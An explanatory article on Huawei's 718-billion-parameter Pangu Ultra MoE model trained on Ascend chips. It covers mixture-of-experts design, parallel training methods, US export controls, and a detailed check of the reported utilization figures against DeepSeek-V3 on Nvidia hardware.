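# Pangu Ultra MoE: Huawei's 718-billion-parameter model trained on Ascend chips

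## Huawei's chips and models before May 2025

On 7 May 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), in which its Pangu Team described a large language model with 718 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The team said it had trained the model on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs, AI chips that Huawei designs, and that the model's calculations had used 30.0% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, a share called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). On most of the tests the team reported, the model scored within a few points of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was then one of the strongest that anyone could download.

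Pangu Ultra MoE was news because Huawei trained it on its own Ascend chips. Since 2019 the United States has restricted what Huawei can buy and which factories may produce its chips. DeepSeek had trained its models on chips from the American company Nvidia.

### How a mixture of experts works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, every token goes through each layer's entire feed-forward network. In a mixture of experts (MoE), many smaller networks called experts replace the single large one in most layers, and each token goes through only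 a few of them.

Pangu Ultra MoE has 256 of these experts in each MoE layer, plus one "shared" expert. When a token arrives, a small component called the router gives each of the 256 a score for that token, and the eight with the highest scores process it. The shared expert processes it too, as it does every token. The layer then adds up the nine outputs. In the standard form of the method each chosen expert's output counts in proportion to its score:

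y = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the eight chosen experts, and g₁ to g₈ are their scores. The router is trained along with the rest of the model, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts by hand.

Only 39 billion of Pangu Ultra MoE's 718 billion parameters, about 5%, are active for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Under that rule (the calculation is not Huawei's), it needs about 234 billion operations per token, and a dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as many.

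The chips must still hold all the experts in memory, including those that a given token doesn't use. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *PanGu-Σ*, their report on an earlier Huawei model, that training a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes of memory for the parameters, their gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the optimizer's records. At the same rate, 718 billion parameters need about 11.5 terabytes, which would fill about 180 chips with 64 gigabytes each and leave no room for intermediate results.

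Since no single chip can hold all the experts, engineers spread them over many chips, which is called expert parallelism. In every MoE layer, each token's data then has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back. If the router favors a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. MoE models save computation but rely heavily on memory and communication bandwidth. This makes them a poor fit for the Ascend chip, which *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes as having a lot of computing power relative to its memory and communication bandwidth.

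### What MFU measures

MFU is the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic rate that goes into calculations the model actually requires:

MFU = (operations needed per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

The "FLOPs" in model FLOPs utilization (MFU) are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of the work. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 100 chips, each capable of at most 300 trillion operations a second, has a combined peak of 30,000 trillion. It trains a model with 10 billion active parameters, which needs 60 billion operations per token (six per active parameter), and processes 200,000 tokens a second. The useful work is 12,000 trillion operations a second, which is 40% of the peak, so the MFU is 40%.

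The missing 60% is lost to waiting for data, idle time, and extra work that the formula leaves out, such as recalculating results that the chips didn't have enough memory to store. A high MFU does not imply a fast cluster. At the same MFU, a chip with half the peak speed does half the work, and it may well reach a higher MFU because a slower chip is easier to keep supplied with data. Comparing the MFU of a dense model with that of an MoE model is also risky, because an MoE model moves more data for each useful operation.

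### Why training is the harder test for a new chip

Chip failures do less harm when running a finished model than when training one. A small group of chips can hold a finished model, and a crash loses only a few answers. Training uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months. After each batch of text, the chips must combine their corrections to the model before any of them can start the next batch, so one slow or broken chip delays the rest.

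Some of the waiting comes from how engineers divide up the model. *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters. The team split the model's layers into eight stages on different chips and fed each batch through in small portions. Later stages sit idle until the first portion reaches them, and early stages run out of work before the last portion is through. With p stages and n portions, this idle share, called the pipeline bubble, is (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n). The team ran 128 copies of the model in parallel on batches of 2,048 text sequences, or 16 per copy. With one sequence per portion, the bubble is 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%, in line with the 30.45% that the team reports. Adding more copies to use more chips makes n smaller and the bubble bigger. The team reduced the bubble to 6.8% by giving each chip six smaller, non-adjacent groups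 of layers instead of one large group.

Long training runs also require saving the model's full state at intervals, so that training can resume after a breakdown. Each copy of the 2023 trillion-parameter model took up 10 terabytes. Ren and colleagues found that when all the machines uploaded their parts at once, the uploads saturated the network and the training failed, so the team had the machines take turns.

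Software matters as much as hardware in training a model. Nvidia and its customers had spent well over a decade writing and debugging training code for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei had to produce much of the equivalent itself. For the 135-billion-parameter model, the team used an attention routine written for Ascend and a routine that overlaps matrix multiplication with communication. These and similar refinements raised MFU from about 43% to over 52% on the same 8,192 chips. The team still relied on some American software, using Huawei's MindSpeed package together with Megatron, a training framework that Nvidia originally developed.

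To save time and memory, chips do most training calculations with low-precision numbers, and rounding errors that would be harmless in a single answer can build up over millions of updates. Problems tend to show up as a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. On a new chip, it is hard to tell whether the model's design or a bug in the chip's software caused the spike.

The Pangu Team attributed its own loss spikes to the dense model's 94-layer depth and made two changes. It rescaled the signals inside each layer according to the number of layers and started training from smaller random values. The team tested the rescaling on a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Only the usual layout produced spikes, and the modified one scored slightly higher on a set of English tests (0.45 against 0.42). According to *Pangu Ultra*, the full run on 13.2 trillion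 tokens had no spikes. This is decent evidence that Ascend chips can complete a very long run without numerical trouble, though it rests on Huawei's own loss curve. Huawei promised the model to its commercial customers, so outside researchers had little to check.

### US export controls up to early May 2025

Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, but depends on foundries (factories that make chips designed by other companies) to produce them. US rules came to affect both design and production.

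US restrictions on exports to Huawei began on 16 May 2019, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the company and 68 of its non-US affiliates, including HiSilicon, to its Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Anyone sending them goods, software or technology subject to US export rules now needed a license, which the Bureau would presume against granting. The Bureau cited a US indictment that accused Huawei of, among other things, violating sanctions on Iran.

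This left a gap, because chips made abroad were often not subject to US rules. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its rules to certain foreign-made products if the supplier knew they were destined for Huawei, according to its summary of the change. The law firm Paul Hastings explained that a foundry with US-designed equipment could no longer supply Huawei-designed chips without a license, again with a presumption of denial. This covered the world's most advanced foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan. That August, the Bureau's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the restrictions beyond chips Huawei had designed. According to US Trade Monitor's *Expansion of U.S. Huawei Restrictions* (2020), the new rule applied to certain foreign-made items whenever Huawei played any part in the deal, including as a buyer or end-user.

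In October 2022 the controls widened from Huawei to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export high-performance chips, computers containing them, or certain chipmaking equipment to China. Americans also needed a license to support the production of the most advanced chips there. The Bureau's stated aim was to slow China's military modernization, including its use of AI. Huawei was already under stricter rules, and the limits on equipment and know-how probably mattered more to it than the limits on chips, since Chinese foundries were its main remaining suppliers. The chip controls may even have helped Huawei commercially, because Chinese AI developers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products had a reason to consider Ascend.

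A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redefined which chips needed a license and extended the requirement to many more countries. The Bureau released the rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. This time the Bureau named the training of advanced AI models on such chips as a concern. It also said it had introduced the 2022 controls with little warning because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts.

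Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists two further rules, a December 2024 rule on chips and chipmaking equipment and a January 2025 framework that covered chips and AI model weights (a model's learned parameters). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) announced two more measures in January. One required foundries to check their customers more carefully. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), the Bureau worried that some chip designers had misled foundries about how powerful their chips were and what they were for. The other measure put 16 companies on the Entity List, partly because they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei", in the Bureau's words as quoted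 on JD Supra. So a chip designed by Huawei may not have been made by a Chinese foundry, and a model trained on Ascend does not by itself prove that China can produce the hardware alone.

### Huawei's earlier models and the DeepSeek standard

Huawei had already trained a larger model than Pangu Ultra MoE. PanGu-Σ, which Ren and colleagues described in March 2023, had 1.085 trillion parameters, about 50% more, and they trained it on only 512 Ascend 910 chips. The chips did not have enough memory, so the researchers kept the optimizer's state in the host computers' memory and updated only the experts in use at each step. Updating only those experts made training 6.3 times faster, at about 70,000 tokens a second. To avoid uneven loads, they used a fixed table instead of a learned router. The table, generated at random before training, sent each token to one expert within a group for its language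 or field. They initialized the model with parameters copied from PanGu-α, an older dense model with 13 billion parameters.

PanGu-Σ is better evidence that Huawei could fit a trillion parameters onto its chips than that it could train them thoroughly. The model was trained on 329 billion tokens, about a fortieth of what the dense Pangu Ultra got two years later. Training took about 100 days. At the quoted speed it should have taken 54, so the cluster must have averaged little more than half that speed. PanGu-Σ still beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baidu, on 11 of 16 Chinese-language datasets.

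In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with further training to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the parameters of both, so other companies could use them and researchers could test them. In the Pangu Team's comparison for *Pangu Ultra*, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 16.0%. The team called V3 the best Chinese model of the time. A Huawei model of similar size and quality would show that a developer could reach that level without Nvidia's chips.

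Huawei's first attempt to match it was the dense Pangu Ultra. The team reported that it scored 80.8% on AIME 2024, one point above R1, and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. The AIME lead means little because one point on a 30-problem exam is less than one problem. In the results from before post-training (the tuning that follows the main training run), Pangu Ultra scored 97.0 and V3 only 51.3 on RACE-High, a reading test, but on DROP, another reading test, Pangu Ultra scored 61.0 and V3 89.0. Such large gaps in both directions suggest that the test conditions or the training data differed, so that comparison is not very informative.

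Matching R1 with a dense model also takes a lot of compute. Pangu Ultra uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token, about 3.6 times as many as V3, in both training and inference. Pangu Ultra's 52% MFU was a poor guide to how efficiently Ascend chips would train a model built like DeepSeek's, because a dense model has no router and no traffic between experts.

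## Designing and training the model, May 2025

Each full-size test of a design would have occupied thousands of chips. The Pangu Team therefore worked out the structure of the expert layers on a small model, then used a simulator to choose the number and width of the large model's layers.

### The search for a design

The small model had about 20 billion parameters, 1.6 billion of them active per token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes two trials of its structure. In the first, the team compared versions with 64, 128, 256 and 512 experts per layer, keeping the number of active parameters the same. Training loss (the model's prediction error on its training text) was clearly lower with 256 experts than with 64 or 128, and going to 512 brought little further gain. In the second trial, every token used nine experts. The router chose all nine in one version, and in the other it chose eight and the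 ninth was a shared expert. The loss was slightly lower with the shared expert.

For the large model the team wanted about 700 billion parameters. To narrow the range of shapes, it started from a published formula that gives the best width (how many numbers represent each token) for a given depth:

ln(width) = 5.039 + 0.0555 × number of layers

About 10,000 configurations remained, and the simulator estimated how well each would run on Ascend 910B chips. It added up the time for every calculation, memory access and transfer between chips, allowed for steps that can overlap, and repeated this for different ways of dividing the model among the chips. These eight did best:

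| Finalist | Layers | Width | Routed experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 7,168 | 256 |
| 2 | 62 | 7,168 | 256 |
| 3 | 66 | 7,168 | 240 |
| 4 | 70 | 6,144 | 256 |
| 5 | 70 | 7,168 | 240 |
| 6 | 70 | 7,168 | 256 |
| 7 | 61 | 7,680 | 256 |
| 8 | 66 | 7,680 | 256 |

All eight have one shared expert and use eight routed experts per token, and each expert has an inner width of 2,048. They also use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens.

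The team chose number 7. Its simulated training throughput was nearly 15% higher than that of number 8, which differs only in having five more layers. Narrower models did worse, by roughly 4% to 25% in the pairs the team cites. A narrower model needs less arithmetic per token, so it should process more tokens per second. The team was therefore probably comparing how much arithmetic the chips completed, which is closer to MFU. If so, the search favored models that keep Ascend chips busy, which are not always the ones that process text fastest.

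Wide layers keep the Ascend chips busy because the chips are better at arithmetic than at moving data. Each expert turns a token's 7,680 numbers into 2,048 and then back into 7,680. Widening the model increases the arithmetic proportionally, but each token still has only 2,048 inner numbers, so memory traffic grows more slowly.

The team also wanted dimensions in multiples of 256, because the chip's matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. This doesn't distinguish the finalists, since 7,168 and 6,144 are multiples of 256 too. The number of experts was a more relevant difference, because raising it from 240 to 256 in an otherwise identical model (number 5 against number 6) lowered inference throughput by 14.4%. However, 256 is a power of two and divides evenly among groups of chips.

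The simulator's predicted times were about 10% too short in both of the checks that the team reports. For a 4.2-billion-parameter model on 128 chips, it predicted 3.03 seconds for one complete training pass, but the real pass took 3.40. For Pangu Ultra MoE, it predicted 15.49 seconds and the measured time was 17.20, but the team ran that simulation only after the real training, so it could not have informed the choice. The team argues that the simulator underestimates the times for all candidates about equally, which would leave their ranking unchanged. That is plausible, but neither check compared two candidates, and some of the gaps between finalists were smaller than the simulator's error.

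Finalist 1 has the shape of DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 61 layers, a width of 7,168, one shared and 256 routed experts with an inner width of 2,048, and eight routed experts per token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts parameters layer by layer and finds 11.3 billion in the experts of each MoE layer. Nearly all of the model's parameters are therefore in its experts, and their number grows in proportion to the model's width. Widening the model by 7%, from 7,168 to 7,680, would raise its total from 671 billion parameters to about 719 billion (the calculation is not Huawei's). Pangu Ultra MoE is, in effect, a slightly wider DeepSeek-V3. The shared shape does not show that Huawei reused DeepSeek's trained weights, an allegation critics made later.

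Although the search covered 10,000 configurations, the finalists all share DeepSeek's attention method, expert size and number of active experts, and differ only in the three quantities in the table. The simulator estimated speed, not quality, and the team does not report training any of the losing finalists to compare how well they learned. Staying close to a design that already worked reduced the risk of choosing without that comparison.

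### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

An uneven load not only makes chips wait but also leaves the neglected experts poorly trained. The usual remedy is a balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the prediction error during training:

balancing loss = α × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f₂₅₆p₂₅₆)

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens that went to expert i, divided by the number it would get under an even load, pᵢ is the average score the router gave expert i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If each token's scores add up to 1, a perfectly even load makes the sum in brackets 1. If every token went to the same eight experts and gave the others a score of zero, each of the eight would have 32 times its even share, and the sum would be 32. Training adjusts the scores rather than the counts, which it cannot change directly because a token either goes to an expert or doesn't. The penalty pushes down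 hardest on the scores of the busiest experts.

The penalty's effect depends on which tokens are counted. A page of mathematics may well need some experts more than others, and counting over that page alone penalizes the router for using them, whereas such differences can cancel out across many unrelated texts. On the 20-billion-parameter model, the team compared counts over a single text sequence, over the few sequences that a chip handles at once, over all the chips that share a set of experts (the expert-parallel group), and over all copies of the model. The widest count tended to give the lowest prediction error, but collecting it from many chips slows training. With a weak penalty (α = 0.0001), counting over the expert-parallel group gave almost the same prediction error, and the team chose that method. A penalty 100 times as strong balanced the load better but made predictions worse.

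DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bias that steers tokens away when the expert is overloaded, and adds only a weak balancing loss computed over single sequences.

Pangu Ultra MoE's experts specialized. The team counted the tokens each expert received from five datasets, including web text, mathematics and programming problems. An even load would give each expert 3.13% of the tokens. Experts' actual shares varied widely by subject, most in layer 60 and least in layer 3. A loose balancing rule should ideally allow this, but the team shows no large model trained under a stricter rule for comparison.

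Some imbalance always remains. One way to handle it is to cap each expert's load, so that tokens above the cap skip the expert and go on to the next layer without its contribution. The team tested a cap of 1.5 times the even share on the 20-billion-parameter model and compared it with dropless routing, which processes every token. Dropless routing had the lower loss, by about 0.008 with 64 experts and 0.017 with 256. Even the larger gap is small, since it means the model gives the correct next token about 1.7% more probability on average. But the gap grew with the number of experts, and the share of dropped tokens rose with model size, from about 6% at 20 billion parameters to about 8% at 718 billion. The team chose dropless routing, which meant it had to handle the uneven loads in some other way.

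### Dividing the model among 6,000 chips

Huawei also used the simulator to choose how to split the model among chips. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications among eight chips in one server, linked by fast connections. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on 16 such servers. One copy of the model therefore runs on 128 chips, and if "6K" means 6,144 chips, there were 48 copies.

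Expert parallelism of four then lets four copies of the model share one set of experts. At each pipeline stage, the 32 chips of four servers jointly hold a layer's 256 experts, or eight per chip. The team kept each expert whole because splitting such small experts eight ways would make their matrices too small for the chip to process efficiently. DeepSeek also used 16 pipeline stages for V3, but it spread the experts 64 ways and used no tensor parallelism. The Pangu Team avoided such a wide spread because of the communication it requires.

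With 16 stages, the pipeline bubble becomes a serious cost. For p stages and n portions per copy, giving each chip v separate blocks of layers, as in the dense model, reduces it to

(p − 1) ÷ (vn + p − 1)

The team reports a bubble of 18.98% with one block per chip and 10.49% with two, which is the arrangement it used. It does not state n, but 64 fits both figures, since 15 ÷ 79 is 19.0% and 15 ÷ 143 is 10.5%. A value of 64 also fits the reported training speed. If each of 48 copies processes 64 portions of two sequences, with 4,096 tokens per sequence, the cluster processes 25.2 million tokens in 17.20 seconds, or the reported 1.46 million tokens a second. Several of these inputs are assumptions, but the agreement suggests that the reported numbers come from one real configuration.

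The formula holds only if every stage has the same amount of work, and the end of the model has more than the rest. It contains a multi-token prediction layer, which predicts an additional token ahead, along with the step that turns the final numbers into words and the loss calculation. Together these take about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary MoE layer, while each block has room for two layers. Putting them all in the last block would have made it 25% too slow and delayed every stage before it. The team moved the prediction layer one stage earlier, next to a single ordinary layer, which cut the excess to 5%.

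### Moving less data and storing less

Links between servers are much slower than links within them, and in a plain exchange a token travels separately to each of its eight experts, most of which are on other servers. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes a two-step replacement. Chips in the same position on the four servers first swap all their tokens, so every server has the whole group's tokens. Each server then sends its own experts the tokens they need over its internal links. By the team's formulas, this cuts traffic between servers from eight copies of each token to three.

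The chips can also calculate while they exchange data. Each portion of text goes through a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out corrections to the parameters. Different portions don't depend on one another, so a chip can run the forward pass of one while it exchanges data for the backward pass of another. No other step immediately needs the corrections to an expert's own parameters, so the Pangu Team moved that calculation into gaps when the chip would otherwise have been idle. Together, these methods let 95% of communication time overlap with calculation. DeepSeek also overlaps the two passes, using a schedule called DualPipe, but the Pangu Team objected that it doubles the memory needed for parameters.

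Memory was short because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Engineers often discard these results and recompute entire layers during the backward pass. The team recomputed only a few steps that free a lot of memory for little extra time: unpacking MLA's compressed record, sorting tokens by expert, and applying the simple function between an expert's matrix multiplications. Recomputing the sorting step helped most because its results take up the most memory. The team also moved some results used in the router's backward pass to the host computer's memory and fetched them shortly before use.

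Dropless routing still left uneven loads across the chips, so the team moved experts between them during training. A planning program forecasts each expert's load by averaging its recent loads, which works because loads change slowly from one step to the next. It then searches for an arrangement that gives every chip a similar total load. Before the next forward pass, the chips swap the experts' parameters and the optimizer's records for them. Because swapping adds overhead, the program rearranges a layer only when its imbalance has grown. The team says the method can remove 80% to 90% of the imbalance between chips, and credits it with a 10% relative gain in MFU.

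### Where the gain in MFU came from

The team reports its gains cumulatively, as percentages of a baseline. With the 18.9% MFU that it gives for the baseline, they convert as follows (the last two columns are not Huawei's):

| Change added | Cumulative gain | MFU | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 18.9% | |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% | 15.8% |
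| Overlapping communication with calculation | 28.6% | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Host optimization | 49.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% |
| Fused operators | 58.7% | 30.0% | 6.4% |

Host optimization added the most, 3.9 percentage points of MFU, although it is unrelated to the weak bandwidth that shaped the model's design. The host is the ordinary processor in each server that sends the AI chips their instructions. When it falls behind, its chips sit idle, and soon the rest of the cluster has to wait for them. The team removed points where the chips and host had to wait for each other, tied processes to particular processor cores, and let the host queue tasks in advance. It also used fused operators, which combine several small steps into one so that the chip doesn't have to write results to memory and read them back. Host optimization and fused operators are both routine software work, and together they contributed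 about half of the total gain. A good part of the low baseline was therefore due to immature software rather than the chip itself.

This breakdown has no row for moving experts between chips. The four changes listed account for all of the rise from 18.9% to 30.0%, so the 10% credited to expert placement must be part of the baseline or another row, or come from a separate test. The team also says the breakdown was measured on about 6,000 chips, but elsewhere gives 18.9% as the result on about 4,000. Larger clusters are generally harder to keep busy, so the mismatch probably doesn't exaggerate the improvement.

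### Stability and reinforcement learning

Huawei published a second report in late May 2025, on the model's architecture and training methods. *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*, a Chinese news article about the report (Zhao, 2025), names Depth-Scaled Sandwich-Norm and TinyInit as two methods that kept the training stable. Depth-Scaled Sandwich-Norm rescales signals before and after the calculation in each part of a layer, and the second rescaling depends on the number of layers. TinyInit sets small random starting values for the model's weights. The team had already used both methods against loss spikes in the dense model of *Pangu Ultra*.

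According to an unsigned summary on ai-grow.pages.dev (2026), TinyInit's starting values have a standard deviation of √(1/(2dL)), where d is the width and L the number of layers. That is about 0.001 for this model, compared with a common default of 0.02. According to the same summary, the two methods together reduced the rate of gradient spikes, sudden jumps in the size of the corrections, from 1.54% to 0.76%. These figures may be unreliable, because the summary wrongly credits Huawei with inventing MLA.

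Zhao writes that training stayed stable over more than 18 "TB" of data, which could mean terabytes of text or, loosely, trillions of tokens. Eighteen terabytes of text would be only a few trillion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

After pre-training, the team tuned the model on example answers, with three that involved reasoning for every one that didn't. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces whatever led to the better ones. This stage is difficult for an MoE model because the system must keep switching between generating text, which depends mostly on memory speed, and training, which depends more on arithmetic. Huawei ran it on CloudMatrix 384. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong et al., 2025) describes this system as 48 servers with 384 Ascend 910C chips, joined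 by a high-bandwidth network and able to share memory. The team had designed the model for the older 910B, so training as a whole seems to have used two generations of Ascend chips.

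## The reported speed and test scores

*Pangu Ultra MoE* reports that the training run reached an MFU of 30.0% and processed 1.46 million tokens a second on about 6,000 chips. Either figure can be calculated from the other using the number of operations per token and the chip's peak speed. The Pangu Team gives neither of those inputs, so checking the two figures against each other requires outside figures and some assumptions. The estimates below are not Huawei's unless attributed to a source.

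### Checking the 30% figure

At six operations per active parameter, each token needs 234 billion operations. Processing 1.46 million tokens a second therefore takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 56 trillion per chip if there were 6,144 chips. If that is 30% of a chip's peak, the peak is about 185 trillion operations a second, or 190 trillion if there were exactly 6,000 chips.

The published peaks of the Ascend 910B are much higher. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found at least four versions of the chip in Huawei's technical documents, with peaks from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second. CSET calculated the peaks with a simple formula:

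peak = 8,704 operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second

A version with 20 cores running at 1.8 billion cycles a second has a peak of 313 trillion operations a second. The 910B2 has 24 cores, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend chips, so its peak at the same clock speed is 376 trillion. *MindVL* (2025), a report on training image-and-text models on Ascend, lists the same peak for the 910B. Huawei doesn't say which version it used, but the 280-trillion version is unlikely because it has half the memory of the others. At 56 trillion, the MFU is 18% if the chip's peak is 313 trillion and 15% if it is 376 trillion.

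Attention explains part of the gap. The rule of six operations per parameter leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek on its training hardware, reports the speed of the same training run under two counts. The speed is 432 trillion operations a second per chip when the count includes every pair of tokens in a text, and 385 trillion when it includes only comparisons with earlier tokens, the ones a language model uses. At DeepSeek's training speed, the difference is about 30 billion operations per token. Since the excluded pairs are about half the total, all the pairs together take about 61 billion. Pangu Ultra MoE has as many layers and attention heads as V3, so its attention takes the same number of operations per token if its heads are the same size and its text sequences are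 also 4,096 tokens long.

The extra prediction layer adds roughly another 3%, judging by the relative layer times that the Pangu Team reports. It is normal to count both this layer and attention. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes AI-written training programs for Ascend and Nvidia chips, adds up the operations one by one, including those for attention and, where the model has one, the extra prediction layer. Attention makes up 26.5% of the total in the smaller of its two Ascend models.

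MFU also depends on which peak is used. Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the computation, and vector units for simpler operations on lists of numbers. CSET found that Huawei counted only the matrix units in the peak of the first Ascend 910 but added the vector units for the 910B. Without them, the peak of the 20-core version falls from 313 to 294.9 trillion, the figure that *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives for the 910B. For a dense model with 405 billion parameters trained on 1,152 Ascend 910B2 chips, China Telecom's cloud service, CTyun, reports an MFU of 44.2% against the whole chip's peak and 47.1% against the peak of the matrix units. Lockwood notes in *Ascend 910* that Huawei still counts both types of unit in the peaks of its 2026 chips.

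The table shows what MFU the reported 1.46 million tokens a second would give under these different conventions:

| Operations counted | Billions per token | Against 294.9 trillion | Against 313 trillion | Against 376 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 234 | 18.9% | 17.7% | 14.8% |
| Plus attention to earlier tokens | 265 | 21.3% | 20.1% | 16.7% |
| Plus attention between all pairs | 295 | 23.8% | 22.4% | 18.7% |
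| Plus the extra prediction layer | 304 | 24.5% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| The same, with 8,192-token sequences | 367 | 29.6% | 27.8% | 23.2% |

The last row comes close to 30%, but it relies on a guess that the team processed one sequence of 8,192 tokens at a time rather than two of 4,096. This would leave the number of tokens per training step unchanged, and the team did use 8,192-token sequences in its 128-chip test. However, it says it trained the large model with two sequences at a time. With this many free choices, a match is easy to find, so the last row shows only that the two figures can be reconciled.

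With 4,096-token sequences, the most generous operation count gives an MFU of 24.5%, and the rest of the gap is unexplained. This is weak grounds for suspecting Huawei of misreporting. CTyun's dense run has a similar but smaller gap. Its stated 62 tokens a second per chip gives an MFU of about 40% by the simple rule, against the reported 44.2%, and attention accounts for less than half of the difference. Huawei's figures are also consistent with each other. Between the baseline on about 4,000 chips and the final result on about 6,000, tokens per second per chip rose by 60% and MFU by 59%. The team therefore seems to have used the same operation count and the same peak for both, whatever they were. Tokens per second is safer than MFU for comparing Ascend with other chips, because it doesn't depend on either.

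### Comparison with Nvidia chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 1,540 tokens a second per chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which comes to the same speed. Huawei's cluster processed about 240 tokens a second per chip.

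| | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 6,000 Ascend 910B | 2,048 Nvidia H800 |
| Tokens per second, whole cluster | 1.46 million | 3.16 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 238 | 1,542 |
| Operations per token, all attention pairs | 295 billion | 280 billion |
| Useful operations per second per chip | 70 trillion | 432 trillion |
| Peak in 16-bit arithmetic | 313 trillion (assumed version) | 989 trillion |
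| Share of that peak | 22% | 44% |

DeepSeek processed more than twice as many tokens a second with a third as many chips. Each H800 handled 6.5 times as many tokens as an Ascend chip and did about 6.2 times as much arithmetic, since V3 needs slightly less of it per token. Most of this advantage comes from the hardware's peak speed, which is 3.2 times as high. That leaves a factor of just under two. (If Huawei used the 376-trillion version, the peaks differ by a factor of 2.6 and the rest is about 2.3.)

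Number formats account for part of the remaining factor. DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Ascend 910 doesn't support 8-bit floating-point numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers for the chip, and the integers are mainly useful for running finished models. Huawei therefore almost certainly trained in 16 bits.

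This also makes DeepSeek's 44% utilization look better than it was, because the paper measures it against the 16-bit peak. If V3 had used 8-bit arithmetic for everything, the relevant peak would be twice as high and utilization would be 22%, the same as the estimate for Ascend. V3 used a mixture of precisions, so its utilization was somewhat higher than Huawei's by this estimate, but much less than twice as high. If Huawei's own 30% is right under conventions like DeepSeek's, the difference is smaller still. Most of the gap therefore comes from slower chips and the lack of an 8-bit format, which better software can't fix.

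The speed gap also affects cost. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. These figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments. At Huawei's reported speed, pre-training on the same 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 17 million Ascend chip-hours. An Ascend chip would have to rent for about 31 cents an hour to match DeepSeek's cost.

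A more recent result suggests that 30% was respectable for such a large sparse model. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Alibaba used to train its Qwen models on 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs. The system reached an MFU of 39% on a trillion-parameter model. Across five workloads, it was 20% to 33% faster than Alibaba's previous system, which implies that the previous one reached about 29% to 33% on the trillion-parameter model. Huawei's 30% is in that range, although the two companies may count operations differently.

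### The rise to 41%

By the end of May 2025, Huawei reported a higher figure. Zhao writes that less than a month of further software work raised pre-training MFU from 30% to 41% on a cluster of about 10,000 chips. In CTyun's tests on Ascend, MFU fell from 47.8% on 1,024 chips to 43.1% on 9,216, so an 11-point increase on a larger cluster is a substantial improvement if Huawei measured both figures in the same way.

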